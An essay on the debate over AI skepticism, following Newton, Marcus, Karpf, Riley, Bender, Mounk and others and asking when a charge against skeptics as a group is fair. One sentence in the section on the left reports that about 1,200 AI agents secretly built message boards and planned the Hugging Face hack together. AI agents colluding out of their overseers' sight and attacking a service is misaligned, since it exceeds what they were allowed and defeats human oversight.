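The best-known charge against AI skeptics as a group is *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, which the technology journalist Casey Newton published in Platformer on 5 December 2024 after a conference on AI in Berkeley. Newton divided AI's critics into two camps. One camp, mostly outside the industry, thinks that AI "is fake and sucks". The other, which includes many people who build or study AI, thinks that it is "real and dangerous". Newton put himself in the second camp. His evidence included a statement by Amazon's security chief that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months.

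Newton also reconstructed the reasoning of the "fake and sucks" camp. In his account, the camp believes that language models can't become superintelligent because they only predict text. It also believes that making them bigger brings diminishing returns, that the limits are permanent, and that investors will probably never get their money back. He then added a conclusion he called "rarely stated", that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive any time soon, if ever, and that language models will soon be forgotten like earlier Silicon Valley fads.

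Newton associated this view with Marcus, but then granted that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". He complained that Marcus's arguments are "extremely useful" to people who do believe it, because they make the belief look academic and rigorous. Newton doesn't use the term "motte and bailey", but his complaint has the structure of a group charge, in which Marcus makes the modest claims and unnamed others make the strong one.

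Marcus answered the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He said he had told Newton by email that artificial general intelligence will come but needs new ideas, and that he had never predicted the disappearance of language models. He compared Newton's complaint to saying that Taylor Swift doesn't endorse murder but some murderers probably like her music. He also wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it", and that even a 5% chance of being wrong was reason enough to prepare immediately.

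This part of Marcus's reply matters most for catastrophic risk. A reader might take his criticism of language models to imply that the future is safe, but he publicly told his own readers that he didn't mean that.

He also rejected the division into two camps, because it implies that a stupid AI can't be dangerous. A system that gets facts wrong can still produce propaganda or choose targets for a weapon. David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, developed this point in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. A technology can do harm by working as intended on a much larger scale than before, or because institutions come to depend on it despite its flaws. Karpf's example is ShotSpotter, a network of sensors that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 the *New York Times* covered a debate about whether ShotSpotter gave the police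 too much power to listen in, in which people took for granted that the system worked. By 2024 the paper was reporting an audit that found the system wasted officers' time.

Karpf and Marcus are right that "fake" and "dangerous" aren't opposites, but their reply fits catastrophes caused by accidents or misuse much better than it fits an AI takeover. Armed drones that misidentify people could kill a great many of them, but a system that can't be trusted with a pharmacy's records seems unlikely to outwit everyone who tries to switch it off.

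Karpf also admitted that anyone who went through his Bluesky posts could surely find him saying some version of "AI is fake and it sucks", probably while laughing at a headline. But he objected to Newton judging a whole camp by its jokes when the same people had written serious critiques. A critic could call the jokes the bailey and the critiques the motte, and jokes do reach people who never read the long essays. But Karpf had published his essay on how technologies fail in April 2023, twenty months before the quarrel, so he didn't write it as a refuge from Newton's attack.

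Edward Ongweso Jr. (2024) was harsher. In *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, he pointed out that Newton had misrepresented the only critic he named in the "fake and sucks" camp. He thought Newton's question of whether AI is "real" distracted readers from the companies' finances and from harms such as deepfakes and discrimination in insurance. The technology critic Paris Marx agreed, in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, that AI "can both suck and be dangerous". But Marx called artificial general intelligence little more than a science-fiction dream of executives and engineers. So although Newton's critics all opposed his essay, Marx and Marcus disagreed about superintelligence, the issue that matters most to a charge about catastrophic risk.

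Newton responded in *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*, and according to Karpf, he still thought his framing was fair. Marcus replied again in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, repeating that skeptics had never denied that the models were improving and had disputed only that they were improving as fast as before. In the same post, he called Newton's concern about the risks of superintelligence legitimate.

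### Do skeptics share a doctrine?

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education and considers himself a skeptic, answered Newton with a list of skeptics in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024). He names eight groups, lists Marcus separately because Marcus fits into several of them, and adds that there are many more.

| Riley's group | Some of its members | What they broadly believe |
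|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet | Language models are weak at reasoning and abstraction, and scale alone won't fix this. |
| Neuroscientists and linguists | Ev Fedorenko, Tom McCoy | Models can reproduce the surface of language without understanding it. |
| Skeptics of AI art and literature | Ted Chiang, Eryk Salvaggio | Art expresses something human that AI only mimics. |
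| Education skeptics | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer | AI in schools is overhyped and may do students' thinking for them. |
| The "DAIR wing" | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender | AI belongs to a long history of technology used for oppression. |
| The "neo-Luddite wing" | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant | The business model is bad, and so is the effect on workers. |
| The "Princeton School" | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | AI can be useful or harmful, but it isn't going to kill everyone. |
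| Technical skeptics | Simon Willison, Sean Trott | People should understand how the models work and where they fail. |
| Gary Marcus | | His criticisms are scientific, economic and social. |

Riley asks whether each of the eight groups thinks that AI is fake or that it sucks, and answers "no" for seven and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites. When he pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton offered only Zitron and the blog Pivot to AI, both neo-Luddite. Riley concluded that Newton had mistaken one group for the whole movement.

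Only the Princeton School is defined by a view about catastrophe. A teacher who joins the education skeptics because students are handing in essays written by chatbots hasn't taken a position on human extinction, and may be very worried about it.

Riley is sometimes generous to his allies. He says the DAIR wing "absolutely" doesn't believe AI is fake, since its members take the power of AI and its builders seriously. But Bender denies that "AI" refers to a coherent technology, and calls the extinction scenarios imaginary. Riley also says Marcus has explicitly played down the risk of doom, and a critic could fairly contrast that with Marcus's call for a treaty. But Marcus said he wanted the treaty as insurance, which is compatible with playing down the risk.

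Riley calls AI skepticism a movement, and Marcus thinks it is fair to study it as one. Some people accept their place in it, such as the programmer Willison (2024), who wrote that his group "sounds right to me". But members of a movement needn't share a doctrine. About the only claim that all of Riley's groups would accept is that companies promise more than their AI delivers, and it would take much more argument to get from that to a view about catastrophe.

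Shackel's permission to charge a group therefore doesn't extend to AI skeptics in general. It could apply to a smaller group who signed the same statement or spoke for the same organisation. The "Stochastic Parrots" team signed a joint reply to the pause letter in 2023, but they made the case for present harms and dismissed catastrophe in the same document, so a critic can quote it without needing a group charge.

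Some charges against groups don't identify a group. In early 2025 the journalist Max Read asked in *the ai backlash backlash* whom Newton and two other commentators, Nate Silver and Ezra Klein, were arguing with. He observed that Silver seemed to be answering two tweets and that Klein named nobody. Read thought their real target was an "ambient, dismissive" attitude on social media, which often annoyed him too. Such an attitude may well mislead people, but a critic has to identify particular people before asking them to choose between two claims or crediting them with correcting themselves.

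### What would justify a group charge

Newton complained that Marcus is useful to people who hold the strong thesis. That is too weak a basis for the charge, because almost any accurate statement about what AI can't do will be useful to someone who wants to believe there is no danger. People who worry about AI risk face the same accusation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has spent decades trying to discuss advanced AI with left-leaning intellectuals, says in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that people regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech.

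Influence isn't enough to support the charge either. An essay in The Philosophical Salon traces AI "denialism" to the stochastic parrots thesis, which it says inspired "a legion" of people convinced that language models understand nothing. That may be true, but a writer isn't responsible for everything said by the people they inspire.

A critic has a better case when someone argues for the strong thesis by citing another person's modest one. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, from autumn 2026, comes near to this. Its writer quotes Bender's complaint about how the news decides who counts as an expert on AI, and says that the real answer to the warnings concerns their framing, not numbers or probabilities. Bender could be entirely right about journalists while the article's title is wrong about AI. Citation of this kind is strong evidence against the person who relies on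 it, because that person has made the bad inference. Taken alone, it is no evidence against the person cited, who can't choose who will cite them. (Bender happens to hold the strong thesis as well, so a critic can quote her directly.)

Endorsement can count for more, depending on what the person endorsed. Karpf wrote that Ongweso "nailed it", so it is fair to hold Karpf to the main argument of Ongweso's essay. Marcus, in his first reply to Newton, listed Bender and fourteen others who had challenged language models. This endorses their criticism of the models, but a critic would have to ignore the request for a treaty in the same post to read it as agreement that AI takeover is a fantasy. Suppose instead that Marcus had praised *The AI Con* for exposing extinction as a fantasy, then told a challenger that he doubted only whether scaling would work. That would be close to conclusive evidence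 of a motte-and-bailey, because he would have used someone else's work to spread the strong claim and defended only the modest one when challenged.

Silence is the weakest of these grounds, because nobody can read, let alone answer, everything others make of their work. It becomes evidence when the person knows about the misuse, could easily correct it, and corrects other mistakes. Newton mentions that Marcus emailed him because he had written about the limits of scaling without citing Marcus's earlier predictions. Someone who follows the coverage that closely can't easily plead ignorance if journalists use his work to deny all danger. But Marcus did object, at length and within a day, when Newton linked him to such a view. Marcus also says that skeptics criticise people like LeCun for playing down the risks.

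Others have corrected their own side too. Willison (2023) shared a warning that saying "AI is useless" destroys a critic's credibility with everyone who has found the tools useful. A fair test would be whether a skeptic objects as readily when allies use their work to dismiss a danger as when companies use it to exaggerate AI's powers. Bender fails this test because she doesn't object when allies use her work that way, but she stays silent only because she agrees with them.

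### "AI denialism"

Critics have increasingly described skeptics as deniers. Yampolskiy's 2021 survey of skepticism about AI risk also appeared under the title *AI Risk Denialism*, where "denialism" meant refusing to accept that AI is dangerous. Many later critics use the label for people who refuse to accept that AI is capable or important.

A person can deny AI's abilities without denying its dangers, or the reverse. Marcus doubts that language models can do what companies promise, but wants a treaty to deal with whatever replaces them. Marc Andreessen expects AI to transform nearly everything, but considers the case for extinction unfounded speculation. A critic who calls both of them deniers can equivocate by proving that some people underrate AI's abilities and leaving readers to think that those people have also been refuted about its dangers.

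In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* (2025), the political scientist Yascha Mounk uses "denialism" to mean denying AI's capability and importance, and describes three "graduated forms" of it. Some articles portray AI as incompetent, some dismiss it as a stochastic parrot, and some argue that people have vastly overstated its economic effects. Mounk concedes a point to each, saying that chatbots do invent quotations, that the models do work by prediction, and that mass disruption of office work had not happened. Yet he calls attempts to deny the coming revolution "little more than cope".

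The three forms differ in how wrong they could be. Anyone can test the claim that AI is incompetent by using a chatbot. The claim about the economy is partly a forecast, and Mounk himself says some distinguished economists accept it. By calling both claims denialism, he makes the forecast look as plainly mistaken as the claim that AI is incompetent.

The essayist Freddie deBoer replied in *The Rage of the AI Guy* that "almost no one is arguing total LLM incompetence". He thought the models could do impressive tricks but made errors too unpredictably to be used for critical work. He asked to see changes as visible as the ones cars and electric light had brought.

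DeBoer's essay may itself contain a motte-and-bailey. Its subtitle is "I'm only asking you to observe the world around you", and he allows that language models may yet change the world. But he also states flatly that they don't reason, and he ends by telling readers that "this is the world we get", which nobody could establish just by observing the world in 2025.

He does argue for it, though. He lists religious and political movements that wrongly expected a complete break with the past, and notes that the Human Genome Project fell far short of what people had promised. He also describes in detail how the AI boom might end, with companies overspending and customers finding the errors too costly, and calls this plausible rather than certain. This is a kind of bridging premise, and a reasonable one about economic promises. It is much weaker about extinction, because nobody would be left to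 record a prediction of extinction that came true.

Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, objected to the word "denialism". She was answering Louis Rosenberg, the chief executive of an AI company, who had written an article called "The rise of AI denialism", and Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had said that critics who call AI a scam were staying out of the discussion about reducing its harms. Bender replied that talk of denialism makes opponents sound afraid, ignorant or wishful, so that nobody has to answer them. She complained that Rosenberg argued with unnamed "pundits" and "influencers". She answered the claim that critics were staying out of the discussion by pointing out that she and Hanna had written a whole book.

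Bender is right that the word "denier" assumes what is in dispute. A denier rejects something already established, and nobody has established that AI will cause a catastrophe. But calling the opposition "resistance" doesn't settle the matter either. Bender rejects the terms shared by AI's promoters and the people who fear it, and wants to talk about labour, data and the industry's power. She can reject those terms and still owe an answer on whether the danger exists. She has said elsewhere that it doesn't.

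### The charge against the left

*The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans's early 2026 article for Transformer, makes the most careful of these group charges. It quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, which had all published versions of the claim that chatbots predict or rearrange text without understanding it. Kagan-Kans thinks this view comes largely from Bender, and that her position is philosophical. She holds that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning even in principle, so no improvement in performance could count against her view. He argues that people who repeat it "thirdhand" think they are describing what AI can do.

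Kagan-Kans compares people who dismiss AI because "it only predicts the next word" to people who dismiss global warming because carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. The figure is correct, but one can't judge the warming from it without also knowing how the gas absorbs infrared radiation. Similarly, the description of AI may be correct about the mechanism, but one can infer little from it about what the mechanism can achieve.

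This charge is better than Newton's, because Transformer quotes the people it accuses and explains how a philosophical claim could turn into a practical one as it spreads. The inference is explicit in the sentence from *The Nation*, which says that nobody can count on AI to learn as a human would because of the way it "knows" things. But the strong claim in this charge is that AI is unimportant, and none of the four quotations mentions catastrophe. Kagan-Kans also concedes exceptions, including Senator Bernie Sanders, and says that left-of-centre politicians are doing better than the intellectuals.

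Those exceptions have since become an open split. In May 2026 the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) criticized Sanders for a "descent into doomerism" after he hosted a panel on AI's existential threat with Max Tegmark. In September *The Nation* itself published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which advised readers to "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively". According to an independent report that Futrelle cites as evidence, about 1,200 AI agents planned the Hugging Face hack together on message boards they had secretly built. Magazines are supposed to publish people who disagree, so accusing *The Nation* of taking both sides would be a weak charge.

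In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman alleges an actual retreat, writing that once "it's just a silly parrot" stops working, "the deniers" fall back on calling the investment financial madness. The dates don't fit this account for Marcus, the best-known skeptic. He was already warning about the economics in March 2024, while he was still making the technical case, and Newton's summary that December listed the two claims side by side. The financial claim also isn't a safer version of the technical one, because AI could become brilliant and still lose investors a fortune, for instance if competition drove its price down to almost nothing.

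### When the accusers make the same move

People who accuse skeptics of a motte-and-bailey can also shift between a modest claim and a strong one. The modest claim is that some skeptics overstate their case, which must be true of any group that large. The strong claim is that skepticism is empty, so nobody needs to read the skeptics.

Newton's essay makes both the strong claim and the modest one. The title calls the comforts of AI skepticism "phony", and Newton owns Platformer, so he can't easily attribute the title to an editor. By the end he claims only that both camps agree AI could go very badly, and that everyone should "spend some time planning" for a world in which scaling keeps working. Marcus agreed, and the first item on his list of what Newton got right was that people should prepare now for more dangerous AI.

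Marcus called Newton's concession about his views "butt-covering", which is close to a motte-and-bailey charge, though Marcus didn't use the term. The charge fails against Newton because he published the bold title and the mild ending together, and when people challenged him, he defended his two camps instead of falling back on the mild claim. It fails against many other skeptics for the same reason.

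A later commentary carried by NEPC, the National Education Policy Center, accuses Newton and his podcast co-host Kevin Roose of again conflating skeptics with deniers. It quotes a remark from their discussion that people who call AI stupid and useless are like an antinuclear movement that doesn't believe in fission. As quoted, the remark is about those people, and they do exist. To prove the accusation, a critic would have to show Newton or Roose applying the comparison to skeptics who don't make that claim.

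The journalist Jesse Singal came closer to a retreat in 2026, after accusing the left of AI denialism. DeBoer responded by asking "What's denialism?" and whether it included pointing out that hallucinations might keep language models out of critical work, or that the promised productivity gains hadn't shown up in the data. In *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, Singal repeated his view that AI is indisputably useful, adding "that's the only claim I'm making, useful". But in the same sentence he said that only someone with their head deep in the sand could deny that AI will have a major impact on society. That is a stronger claim, because a tool can be useful without having a major impact on society.

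Singal does connect the two claims. He argues that AI now matches paid workers at a growing number of tasks, including translation, copy-editing and several kinds of coding, and that this threatens their jobs. DeBoer can dispute that premise, so Singal isn't using the modest claim that AI is useful to avoid criticism, though he plainly claims more than that. But their dispute is about work, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who also expect AI to change a great many jobs, could accept most of Singal's case without worrying any more about extinction.
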